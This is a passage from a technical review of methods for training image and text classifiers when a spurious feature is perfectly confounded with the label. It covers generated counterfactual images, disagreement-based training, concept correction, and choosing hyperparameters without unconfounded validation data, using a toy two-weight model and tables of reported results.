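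The method works only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Darlow and colleagues make the same assumption when they edit codes, and Jung and colleagues restrict their problem to this case. If the core feature were easier to learn, the generator would turn the seven into a three but keep its colour and the label "seven". This is the "core feature flipped" row in the two-weight model, and training on such copies leads to the purely spurious rule. No one could detect the mistake from the confounded data alone, but a person would see it by looking at a few translated images.

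Several spurious features at once are also a problem for the method. On digits with five of them, including the digit's colour, the background texture and letters beside the digit, it reached 49.5 percent accuracy, compared with 36.8 percent for ordinary training.

### Generators that learned from more varied images

In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) use a pretrained generator instead of building a new one. In a GAN trained on many categories, shifting the inner representation along some directions changes the viewpoint or background, and each direction has the same effect on every category. The method applies such shifts, generates the image and keeps the category label. The shifts don't depend on the category, so the new viewpoints and backgrounds don't either. Mao and colleagues note that sampling without any shift reproduces the biases of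 the generator's training set.

They also measured how much ImageNet labels depend on these incidental factors. A classifier given only the estimated viewpoint and background factors predicted the label up to eight times better than chance. A network trained with steered images reached 39.3 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that breaks many of the usual links between objects and their surroundings, which was over nine points above the published benchmark.

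Their generator, BigGAN, was trained on ImageNet, as was the classifier. It can show a ladle from an unusual angle because its training images include other objects from that angle. If it were trained only on ten digits, each in its own fixed colour, any direction in its latent space that changes the colour might change the digit too. To help with perfectly confounded data, the generator would have to learn about the spurious feature from other images.

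Two papers report that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can combine features in new ways even when the features match perfectly in training. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) reports this for a benchmark in which every feature predicts the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) identifies the stage of training at which the generated images are most useful, and uses low-fidelity images. The low fidelity may explain why the finding doesn't contradict the example of the green zeros. A generator that fits its training distribution only roughly may mix features that always occurred together, whereas one that reproduced the distribution exactly never would.

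In the diffusion papers, the new images have no labels. Several classifiers are trained together and rewarded for disagreeing on these images, in the hope that some will use a different feature. On coloured shapes, up to 11 percent of the classifiers moved away from colour, compared with 14 percent when real images with new combinations of features were available. For ethnicity, the shares were 23 percent with generated images and 38 percent with real ones on one set of faces, and 9 and 14 percent on another. Most classifiers kept the easy feature, and someone still has to choose which classifier to use.

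*DDB* (2025) instead fills groups by using a diffusion model to change the core feature of common images and leave the rest alone. For instance, a waterbird on water would become a landbird on water, and its label would change too. In the two-weight model, this turns (1, 2) with label +1 into (−1, 2) with label −1. The new example requires −w1 + 2·w2 = −1, which is the condition w1 − 2·w2 = 1 again. Here the edit has to replace the core feature completely, because any part of the old bird that remains contradicts the new label. The paper mainly addresses groups that are too small for reweighting, a milder problem than an empty group.

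*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) created a strong correlation between patients' sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in a set of chest X-rays. Adding synthetic scans to the biased training data improved the classifier. The synthetic scans came from three kinds of generator, which either edited real scans or produced new ones from scratch. Sex is a spurious feature that no one could mask or repaint in a scan. However, the correlation was strong but not perfect, which makes the problem easier.

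### A 2026 method that needs overlap

*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (Dance, Orbanz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating images with a chosen attribute, such as a digit, while an unwanted attribute, such as colour, keeps the distribution it has in the whole dataset. The method starts from the real images with the chosen attribute and learns a gradual transformation, called a flow, that corrects their mixture of colours.

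The method requires a dataset that records both digit and colour. It also requires overlap, meaning that every digit has at least some fixed positive probability in every colour. Part of the training objective divides by that probability, as reweighting does, so an empty group again causes division by zero.

The method relies on overlap, as one of their theorems shows. Under overlap, the images it aims to generate have the same support as the real images with that attribute, meaning that both distributions cover the same range of images. If all the zeros in the data are red, the theorem doesn't apply, because the target distribution would include green zeros and the starting images don't.

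Their experiments fill every group. One uses the digits 1 and 6 in colours from blue to red, where x is the share of red. The probability of a six is

1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x − ½)))

With w = 5, the strongest setting, this percentage ranges from 7.6 for pure blue to 92.4 for pure red, so both digits occur in every colour. In a test with celebrity faces, where all four combinations of sex and hair colour also occur, the flow roughly halved the distance between the starting images and the target distribution. The method corrects the proportions of existing combinations well, but it can't supply one that is missing from the data.

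### How good are the images under confounding?

Monteiro and colleagues propose three checks for a network that edits images. If asked for no change, the network should return the same image. If it makes a change and then reverses it, it should recover the original image. If asked to change one feature, it should give that feature the requested value and leave the others unchanged.

These checks used images of digits whose hue, a number from 0 to 1, depends on the digit in some training sets. In the confounded sets, digit d has an average hue of d/10 + 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This leaves many combinations of digit and hue with practically no examples, but the confounding isn't perfect, because the hues of neighbouring digits overlap. A classifier that used only the hue would be right on roughly 70 percent of the images. In a third kind of training set, 1 percent of the images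 have a random hue, so every combination can occur.

All tests used unconfounded digits. The table shows the average hue error, in percentage points, when each of three versions of a VAE is used to change a digit's hue. Resampling means drawing the training images so that digit and hue become as independent as the data allow.

| Training data | VAE, β = 1 | VAE, β = 2 | VAE with normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
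| No confounding | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Confounded, 1% random hues, resampled | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Confounded, 1% random hues | 12.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Confounded, missing combinations, resampled | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Confounded, missing combinations | 11.6 | 10.1 | 14.3 |

Neighbouring digits have average hues 10 points apart, so with an error of 10 to 14 points the new colour is typically off by about one class. The digit survived in about 99 percent of these edits, so the editor damaged the spurious feature, which it was supposed to set, far more than the core feature. Including 1 percent of images with random hues largely fixes the colour error if the data are resampled, although the 12.2 in the third row varied greatly between runs. Without those images, the error stays at 6 to 7 points even with resampling. The GAN that Monteiro and colleagues tested couldn't be trained on the data with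 missing combinations, because its training requires resampled images as a target.

Measuring the quality of edited images is also hard without unconfounded data. Monteiro and colleagues trained networks on unconfounded data to predict digit and hue, then used them to check whether each edited image shows the requested values. When they instead trained the networks on the confounded data with 1 percent random hues, digit accuracy fell from 99.2 to 90.7 percent and the average hue error rose from 1.4 to 6.3 points. A network trained on perfectly confounded data could predict the digit from its colour and count a failed edit as a success. For photographs, people have to inspect the images.

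A stronger edit can also damage more of the picture. On celebrity faces, Monteiro and colleagues compared an editor that carried over all the details of the original image with one that carried over only some. The second was better at producing the requested smile (F1 score of 0.93 against 0.85), but when the edit was supposed to change nothing, it changed the image almost six times as much as the first. If the core feature is a fine detail of the face, such a change could alter the correct label.

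### Traces of the edit

Edited images usually differ from real ones in small ways that a classifier can learn, which is most clearly a problem when the differences match the label. If someone pastes plasters only beside melanomas, the edge of the cut-out indicates cancer in every edited image, and the network learns a new spurious feature in place of the old one. Pasting plasters onto benign photographs too, in the same way, removes that link.

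Sauer and Geiger's generator sometimes leaves part of the original object, such as a dog's snout, in the background. This does little harm to a classifier that predicts the shape, because the background's label is drawn independently of the shape's. Sauer and Geiger also note that the new object usually covers the remains.

Editing traces that are the same for every label can still cause problems because they distinguish edited images from unedited ones. Suppose there are two labels, and every original has one copy with the spurious feature flipped. A network could then predict the label that matches the spurious feature in images without traces, and the other label in images with them. This rule fits every original and every copy without using the core feature. If the new value is chosen at random instead, the rule no longer fits, since the spurious feature carries no information about the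 label in the copies. But the network could still fit the data by using the core feature in images with traces and the spurious feature in images without them. Real images have no traces, so in use this network would still rely on the spurious feature, as if it had never been trained on the copies.

Training only on images that have passed through the generator removes the second rule, because that rule helps only when some training images are unedited. But the classifier then sees no real images until it is in use, and generators can leave large traces. When Monteiro and colleagues ran their VAE (β = 1) without requesting any change, the average distance between input and output was 6.0 after training on unconfounded digits and 9.2 after training on confounded digits with missing combinations. The distance was 19.0 for a version that ignored the input image and drew a random digit of the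 same class and hue.

It is unclear how often classifiers exploit traces of image generation in practice. Sauer and Geiger combined 50,000 real coloured digits with different numbers of generated ones. With fewer than 10,000 generated images, accuracy was barely above that of ordinary training, and adding more always helped. This could mean that the network treated generated images as a separate case, or that it memorized the few it had. With enough generated images, the network reached 95.1 percent accuracy on real digits, so most of what it learned carried over.

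Training on real objects pasted onto random backgrounds cut the background gap to 0.2 points, while training with the CGN's images left it at 3.3 points. Sauer and Geiger attribute the CGN's larger gap partly to the remaining differences between generated and real images. However, training on the pasted photographs gave much lower accuracy on the original images, 73.3 percent compared with 94.2 percent for training with the CGN's images.

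## What can be done when no one can draw a mask or edit the image?

To draw a mask or edit an image, someone must know which feature is spurious before training starts. Without that knowledge, a researcher can train several models that use different features and choose among them afterwards, or start from a network pretrained on the images without labels. If people know which concept is irrelevant but can't point to it in the image, they can mark it in the network's internal representation.

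### Penalizing what the last model used

A method by Ross and colleagues, find-another-explanation, makes its own masks. It first trains a network normally and marks the positions in each training image where the gradient is at least about two thirds as large as the largest one. It then trains a second network with the gradient penalty on those positions, adds the second network's marks to the mask, trains a third network, and so on. Ross and colleagues stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. A person who knows the task then looks at the explanations and picks a network. That person supplies the missing information by recognizing a good rule, without having to locate a bad one in advance.

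In the two-weight model, ordinary training gives w = (0.2, 0.4). The gradient for x1 is half as large as the gradient for x2, so the method masks only x2, and a strong penalty on that gradient moves the second model close to (1, 0). The second model relies on x1, so the next mask covers both inputs. Penalizing both gradients is the same as weight decay, which gives w = (1, 2)/(5 + λ), so the third model again relies mostly on x2, the spurious input.

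The experiments follow a similar course. On the toy colour images, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-middle rule. No other rule was left for the third, so its explanations were noisy and it did no better than guessing. On the decoy digits, one round of marking, with no hand-drawn mask, raised accuracy to about 96 percent, the same as a network trained on plain digits. By the last round, the networks had partly gone back to using the swatches. Ross and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because a mask that covers both features no longer favours either one, as in the two-weight model.

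They also tested on a table of tumour measurements to which they had added four flower measurements. The flower species always matched the tumour type. The first network averaged 92 percent accuracy, but 81 percent when the test data lacked the flower columns. Later networks had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy, with smaller gradients on the flower columns.

Like hand-drawn masks, these automatic masks can't separate colour from shape in coloured digits, and a person looking at the explanations couldn't easily tell a network that uses colour from one that uses shape.

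### Training models to disagree on unlabelled images

Ross and colleagues suggest labelling the examples on which their networks disagree. Two later methods make this disagreement part of training. They use unlabelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will work, such as photographs of birds on all kinds of backgrounds. The images only have to include combinations that the training data lack, because a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background give different answers on those combinations.

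Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network in the ordinary way and then a second with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. For two labels, let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the two networks give to the first label. The penalty on one unlabelled image is

−log [ p1·(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)·p2 ]

If both networks give the first label a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.9. If the second network gives it 0.01 instead, the penalty is 0.02. The full loss is the classification loss on the training data plus α times this penalty. This method is called D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training.

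Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Colour and shape each take two values and always match in the training data, the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data consist of the two combinations missing from the training data. The second model then has to use only shape. The proof depends on the unlabelled data containing those combinations.

In the two-weight model, the first model outputs −0.6y on a counterexample. The second must fit the training data, so it outputs (2·w1 − 1)·y there, which has the opposite sign whenever w1 is above one half. The intended rule (1, 0) meets this condition, but so does (2, −0.5), which gives the spurious input a negative weight. Requiring the models to disagree therefore rules out the spurious rule but is not enough to determine the intended one.

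Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, all of which have to classify the training data correctly. To make the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data as statistically independent as possible, the loss penalizes the mutual information between each pair of heads, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. DivDis does not reward heads for giving opposite answers, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. An optional term keeps a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

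### How the unlabelled data affect the result

If the unlabelled images have the same confound as the training images, every model that fits the training data gives nearly the same answers on them. Nothing can then push the models apart. The proportion of counterexamples also matters, as the two-weight model shows if uncorrelated outputs stand in for independent predictions. Let q be the share of counterexamples in the unlabelled data. The first model outputs y on ordinary examples and −0.6y on counterexamples. If the second outputs o·y on counterexamples, the two are uncorrelated when

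(1 − q) − 0.6·q·o = 0

This determines the second model:

| Counterexamples in the unlabelled data | w1 | w2 | Output on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | −3.5 | 15y |
| 50% | 1.33 | −0.17 | 1.67y |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.56y |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Independence works well here when matching examples and counterexamples are about equally common. When counterexamples are rare, the second model relies heavily on the spurious input in reverse, and when there are only counterexamples, the second model gives no answer on them. Rewarding disagreement works best when every unlabelled example is a counterexample, because on matching examples it pushes the second model towards answers that the training labels contradict.

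*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested both methods on unlabelled data that ranged from only counterexamples to an even mixture. Neither method was best on every mixture, and the results depended strongly on the mixture used. This is a problem in practice, because someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't measure how often it matches the label.

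### Results under perfect confounding

Lee and colleagues removed all counterexamples from the training sets of three standard benchmarks. They used the original validation images or texts as the unlabelled data, then used 16 labels to choose between two heads. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In the first set of faces, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. In the second, the label is whether the face is rated attractive and the spurious feature is a smile.

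| Method | Waterbirds | Faces, open mouth | Faces, attractive | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 71.5 |

Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 55.6 percent, which is close to guessing between two labels, so its 47.1 percent is less of a gain over ordinary training than it looks. The model may have followed the background less consistently, but it hadn't learned to recognize the birds.

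The gain comes from making the heads differ as well as from the 16 labels. Lee and colleagues also trained two networks independently and used labels to pick the better one, which gave 36.0 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 34.8 percent for the plain pair. Two ordinary networks both learn the background, so neither is a good choice.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three confounded datasets of their own. In one version, the unlabelled images came from the test conditions. In the other, they showed different objects: digits 5 to 9 in random colours for a classifier of digits 0 to 4, other garments for a classifier of coats and dresses, and animals and other objects for a classifier of cars and trucks. Accuracies are in percent:

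| Training data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, images from test conditions | D-BAT, images of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Zero or one above a coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Zero or one above a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

In the version with other objects, ordinary training reached 27.1 percent on the coloured digits because there were only five classes. The unlabelled images need to combine features in new ways, but they can show objects other than the ones the classifier has to recognize. However, images of unrelated objects helped much less with cars and trucks.

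DivDis reached over 75 percent on cars and trucks, where refitting the last layer of an ordinarily trained network gave about 61 percent. Refitting can only use features the network has already learned. The disagreement penalty acts during training, so it can make the inner layers represent the cars and trucks as well.

Both methods have difficulty when several easy features match the label. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a dataset whose images consist of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment, and a car or truck. All four tiles always matched the label in training. With four heads, the best head for each tile reached 99.4 percent accuracy on digits, 75.1 on house numbers and 66.1 on garments, but only 53.4 on cars and trucks. A network trained for the cars and trucks alone reached 68.7 percent at this low resolution, so the heads had learned little about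 the hardest feature. Two heads did worse on every tile. The right number of heads depends on how many features match the label, which is usually unknown.

Lee and colleagues also tried their method on real chest X-rays, where a drain often accompanies a collapsed lung. The AUC rose slightly for patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737, and barely changed for those with one (0.904 and 0.902). The correlation between drains and collapsed lungs in these scans isn't perfect. The unlabelled set also contained equal numbers of scans with and without drains, so someone had to know which scans showed a drain.

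### How many labels does the choice need?

With two possible labels and two heads, exactly one head is right on any image where they disagree, so labeling one such image can be enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues have a person label the images on which the heads' outputs differ most. On the images of digits above cars or trucks, one label was enough to find the better head. If the better head is right on 90 percent of the disputed images, labeling one chosen at random identifies that head 90 percent of the time, and using the majority of three does so 97 percent of the time.

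Labels on random images are less useful, because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number for N heads,

m = 2·(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the two best heads and δ the accepted probability of picking the wrong one. For two heads and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10. These are upper limits, but they show that the choice is cheap only when one head is clearly better.

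On Waterbirds and the faces, DivDis with 4 labels did better than either adding 128 labelled images to the confounded training set or using them to refit the last layer. Refitting did better than DivDis on Waterbirds (89.9 against 82.4 percent) when each refit used 224 labelled photographs, as in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. DivDis needs fewer labels, but it also needs unlabelled images.

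Pagliardini and colleagues pick the better of their two networks by its accuracy on validation images. In the perfectly confounded datasets, the spurious feature is random in the validation images, so this choice also uses labelled counterexamples.

A person can sometimes choose between the two heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues made a heat map for each head on one training image, which showed a digit above a vehicle. The first head relied on the digit and the second on the vehicle, so a person who knows that the vehicle matters could pick the second head at once.

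### Disagreeing for the wrong reason

The second network can satisfy the disagreement penalty without learning another feature. If the unlabelled images differ from the training images in some obvious way, such as being taken with a different camera, the network can detect the difference, use the old spurious feature on training images, and reverse its answer on unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as the main limitation of D-BAT. Traces left in edited images cause a similar problem.

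In experiments, large networks learned such shortcuts more easily and needed a weaker penalty. The best values of α ranged from 1 to 0.000001. The unlabelled images therefore have to resemble the training images in every respect except the combinations of features, which is hard to arrange without knowing what those features are.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried a method that needs no unlabelled images. It searches for a small change to each training example that makes the two models disagree most. This worked for points in a plane but not for deep networks on images, which are so sensitive that a tiny change nearly always produces disagreement. A network can then disagree without using another feature of the image.

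### Features learned without labels

Self-supervised pretraining trains a network on images without labels, so a feature gains no advantage from matching the label. Tsirigotis and colleagues use a contrastive method, which trains the network to give similar representations to two randomly altered copies of the same photograph and different representations to different photographs. To tell photographs apart, the network has to record much of what varies among them, whether or not it relates to the label.

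They then freeze the network and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from its features. This classifier tends to rely on the spurious feature, so in the final stage they use its predictions in place of the unknown colour labels to train the whole network further with logit adjustment.

On the robot-arm photographs, this method reached 59.6 percent accuracy when each shape appeared in two of the six colours, compared with about 32 percent for ordinary training and 31 percent for group DRO. The next table gives estimates of its accuracy on unseen combinations, assuming it made no errors on the seen ones.

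| Colours per shape in training | Test accuracy (%) | Estimated accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.6 | 39 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 61 |
| 4 | 91.1 | 73 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 88 |

Guessing among six shapes would give about 17 percent accuracy, so even with two colours the network had learned something about shape that carried over to new colours.

Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the gain on this dataset to the pretraining. With three colours per shape, they compared logit adjustment using the true colour labels with logit adjustment using the linear classifier's predictions. The gap was large, so the predictions were a poor substitute for the true labels, and the adjustment can't explain the improvement. Tests of the pretrained features also support their explanation. With no further training of the network, a linear classifier on these features identified the shape correctly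 in 66.1 percent of test photographs, compared with 47.7 percent for a network trained in the ordinary way. Another linear classifier identified the colour correctly in 87.2 percent, so the features contained information about both.

The same measurement on coloured digits was much less encouraging. After pretraining on a set with 1 percent counterexamples, a linear classifier identified the digit in 27.0 percent of test images and the colour in 96.0 percent. Training without labels doesn't remove the advantage of an easy feature such as colour, which also helps the network tell images apart. Results also depend on the pretraining method. On the damaged photographs with 1 percent counterexamples, three self-supervised methods gave 62.5, 59.7 and 50.1 percent.

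In the robot-arm experiments, pretraining used only the training set, so it added no new photographs. It did add an assumption about which alterations leave an image essentially the same. If the random alterations include colour changes, as is common in contrastive training, they resemble counterfactual edits, although nobody chose them for the task.

Pretraining alone can't resolve perfect confounding. In the robot-arm data, each colour still occurs with at least two shapes, so the final classifier fits the labels better if it uses shape. If each shape always had its own colour, a classifier trained on the pretrained features could again fit every example using either colour or shape. Logit adjustment with the true colours would give every network zero loss. The pretrained features would make a few labelled counterexamples more useful, as ImageNet features did for Waterbirds, but someone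 would still have to provide them.

### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Sometimes a person can describe the spurious feature, such as "the colour gray", but can't mark it in the image because it occupies the same pixels as the core feature. For such cases, Stammer and colleagues split the classifier into two parts. The first part turns an image into a table with one row for each object and columns for its shape, size, material and colour. The second part predicts the class from the table. A person can mark a column or an entry as irrelevant, and the training loss penalizes the second part for relying on it.

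They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial scenes of coloured objects. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is gray in all training and validation scenes of this class, but its colour is random in the test scenes. The second class requires a small sphere and a small metal cube, and its training spheres are always metal. The third class has no confound. The combinations missing from training resemble those in the skin-lesion data more than those in the coloured digits. A large cube may also appear in scenes of other classes, so its colour alone need not determine the label.

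The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three classes. Stammer and colleagues simulated the person's corrections, using exact outlines of the relevant objects for the ordinary image network and the true class rules for the two-part network.

| Network | Confounded validation scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Image network with object outlines | 99.7 | 70.8 |
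| Two-part network | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Two-part network with corrected concepts | 100.0 | 91.3 |

The outlines hardly helped, because they show the network which cube matters but not that its colour is irrelevant. Correcting the concepts raised accuracy by almost ten points. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the first part's output with the true table of objects, the corrected network reached nearly perfect test accuracy, so the remaining errors came mostly from the first part misreading objects.

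The true class rules nearly reveal the answer, so a more realistic test used the single rule "never rely on the colour gray" for all classes. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but the average over the three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 percent. The rule seems to have lowered accuracy where gray was not the problem, though the size of the loss is uncertain because results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs.

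Stammer and colleagues could mark "gray" separately from "cube" because they had already trained the first part of their model on the original version of these scenes, with the correct properties of every object as labels. A researcher with confounded photographs and no such labels would need another way to obtain the concepts. If a network learned its concepts only from scenes in which every large cube is gray, it might combine "large cube" and "gray" into one concept, and nobody could then mark only the color as irrelevant.

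### Concepts inside a language model

A language model has no ready-made table of concepts, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) obtains something similar with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's inner activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The test task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Gender is perfectly confounded with profession in the training texts, where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women.

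The SHIFT method identifies the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. A reviewer reads passages that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to profession. The method then switches off the irrelevant ones, such as features that respond to "she" or to women's names. The researchers can then retrain the final layer on the same confounded biographies. The retrained classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even on female professors and male nurses.

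The two-weight model shows why retraining helps. Switching off x2 in the ordinary solution leaves w = (0.2, 0). The output then has the right sign on every counterexample, but it is only 0.2y, which a little noise could reverse. If the model is retrained with x2 switched off, fitting the data requires w1 = 1, so the same confounded data now lead to the intended rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, keeps unwanted concepts switched off while a language model trains on the new task, so the model has to fit the data without them.

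This method doesn't require anyone to write a new biography or label a male nurse, but the person still has to recognize that gender is irrelevant. The list also needs features for gender that are separate from those for profession. The autoencoders can learn this separation because they train on a large, varied collection of text in which men and women appear in both professions. As with the tables of objects, the separation doesn't come from the confounded data.

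## How can settings be chosen when the validation data share the confound?

Nearly every method described so far has a setting to choose, such as the strength of a mask penalty or the number of steps in an edit. People usually train with several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, labelled examples kept out of training. If those examples come from the same perfectly confounded source, a network that uses only the swatch gets them all right, so no setting can score higher.

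The outcome is often worse than a tie. The swatch helps with untidy handwriting, so a network that uses it does better on confounded images than one that uses only the digit. The two-weight model shows the same effect. Suppose training minimizes the prediction loss plus weight decay of 0.1·(w1² + w2²) plus the mask penalty λ·w2². The validation loss is the prediction loss on new confounded examples:

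| λ | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Output on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 100% | −0.59y |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 100% | −0.32y |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 100% | 0.43y |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 100% | 0.84y |

Validation accuracy can't separate the four settings, and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss would switch the penalty off and get every counterexample wrong. The same reversal can happen with real networks. On Stammer and colleagues' artificial scenes, the plain image network narrowly beat the two-part network on the confounded validation scenes but did much worse on the test scenes.

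### Validation images with counterexamples

Researchers usually avoid the problem by choosing settings on images in which the spurious feature doesn't follow the training pattern. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) do this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, which compares eight methods on five image datasets. For each method, they try 16 random combinations of settings, keep the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups, and rerun those three with different random seeds. They report that a poor choice of settings, even from a carefully chosen range, can lower worst-group accuracy by over 70 percent. Tsirigotis and colleagues point to an earlier comparison in which many methods that train without group labels did much worse when the settings were also chosen without them.

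But anyone who has such validation images has the counterexamples that the training data lack, and could also train on them. A fair comparison would give the same images to a simpler method, such as refitting the last layer.

One defence of choosing settings with counterexamples is that the choice takes very little information from them. Picking one of 16 combinations uses at most four bits, far too little to teach a network what a seven looks like. Heo and colleagues' experiment with half-image decoys supports this. For ordinary training, they chose the learning rate, optimizer, weight decay and initialization that worked best on validation digits with mismatched decoys, and the network still did only slightly better than guessing in the test. Counterexamples used this way help only if one of the candidate settings already leads to a good rule.

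### What the main experiments validated on

The table lists the data that researchers used to choose settings, or to choose between finished networks, in experiments from the earlier sections.

| Experiment | Data used for the choice | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, half-image decoys | Digits with the decoy of another digit | All of them |
| Heo and colleagues, skin lesions | Random tenth of the photographs | No malignant lesion with a patch |
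| Heo and colleagues, plant leaves | Random tenth of the photographs | Not stated |
| Rieger and colleagues, decoy digits | A validation set | Not stated |
| Rieger and colleagues, coloured digits | Not stated | Almost certainly |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Images with a random spurious feature | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 labelled images or texts | Yes |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | The test images | Yes |
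| Ross and colleagues | None for the penalty strength, which they set by comparing loss terms | No |

The mismatched decoys matter more for some of Heo and colleagues' results than for others. For the gradient penalty alone, they tried strengths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and separately tuned weight decay over values from 0.0001 to 10. This gave a better result than varying only the strength. The tuned weight decay probably explains much of the difference, and they chose it using validation digits that were all counterexamples.

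The method that combines worst-case changes with the gradient penalty also needs a well-chosen limit on the changes, because it loses much of its accuracy when the limit is too small. Validation digits with the usual decoys would not have shown that a larger limit was better.

For interval bounds, however, Heo and colleagues usually chose the largest range for which training still converged. When they added the gradient penalty, they set its strength to 1 in every experiment. Neither choice needs a counterexample, and interval bounds with the gradient penalty were as accurate as the other pairing. This result is the best evidence from this dataset that masks can work without counterexamples for tuning, although the researchers still used the mismatched digits to choose the learning rate and the other basic settings.

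In the skin lesion data, neither the training nor the validation photographs include a malignant lesion with a patch. A network that predicts "benign" whenever a photograph contains a patch makes no validation errors by doing so, so tuning can't have selected against that rule. For the plant leaves, Heo and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs but don't state whether they did the same in the validation photographs. If they kept the original validation backgrounds, the gains on leaves are more impressive than those on the decoy digits, because no altered images were used for tuning.

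For the decoy digits, Rieger and colleagues write that they chose the penalty strength "via cross-validation on the validation set", but they don't describe the shades in that set. For the coloured digits, the setting chosen for expected gradients gave a constant prediction, which suggests, as explained earlier, that they chose it using digits with misleading colours. Those digits may have been a validation set or the test set itself, since their supplement plots test accuracy for different penalty strengths. Someone tuning CDEP with only confounded digits might do worse than Rieger and colleagues, though perhaps not by much, because accuracy rose with penalty strength. A rule such as "use the strongest penalty that still lets the network fit the training data" might have found a similar value.

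Accuracy on confounded validation data can't be used to choose the settings of methods that generate images either. A classifier that ignores the generated images and relies on colour will get 100 percent, so generating no images would appear to be best. This accuracy also can't be used to choose the number of editing steps in Darlow and colleagues' method. A person could choose that number by checking the edited images for damage, which is easy with digits but much harder with X-rays.

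### Matching the two loss terms

Ross and colleagues propose a rule for setting the mask penalty without using validation accuracy. They recommend increasing λ, the penalty's weight, until the penalty term is about as large as the prediction loss. If the penalty is much smaller, training can settle on a solution that ignores the mask. If it is much larger, the prediction loss becomes negligible, and their network did no better than guessing in that case.

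A plot of test accuracy against λ supports the rule. Accuracy was highest where the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and setting λ ten times too high or too low made little difference. In most of the experiments, λ = 1,000 made the terms roughly equal.

Researchers have to compare the penalty with the prediction loss early in training, because the prediction loss on confounded data soon falls towards zero. Matching the two terms also works better across experiments than using a fixed λ. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the gradients of an otherwise identical network 255 times smaller, and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller. A λ copied from a paper that used the 0 to 1 range would then be far too small, but matching the terms corrects for the change. Rieger and colleagues used a fixed strength and suggest that setting it in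 proportion to the training loss might make training more stable.

Suppose the two-weight model with weight decay of 0.1 starts training from w = (0.1, 0.1). The prediction loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the penalty is 0.01·λ, so they match at λ = 49. The trained model then outputs 0.90y on a counterexample. Dividing λ by ten changes the output to 0.78y, and multiplying it by ten changes it to 0.91y, so λ need not be exact here, as Ross and colleagues also found.

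If training starts from (0.3, 0.3) instead, the model already fits the data almost perfectly, with a prediction loss of 0.01. The penalty is 0.09·λ, so the two terms are equal at λ = 0.11. With that setting, the trained model outputs −0.30y on a counterexample, which has the wrong sign. Equal loss terms therefore don't guarantee that the penalty is strong enough to overcome the advantage of the spurious input. Matching the terms is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for it is one plot for an unnamed dataset, and Ross and colleagues needed test images to draw it.

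The rule also covers only one setting. It doesn't help choose the weight decay, which seems to have mattered a good deal for the half-image decoys, or choose between methods.

### Balancing accuracy over a biased network's guesses

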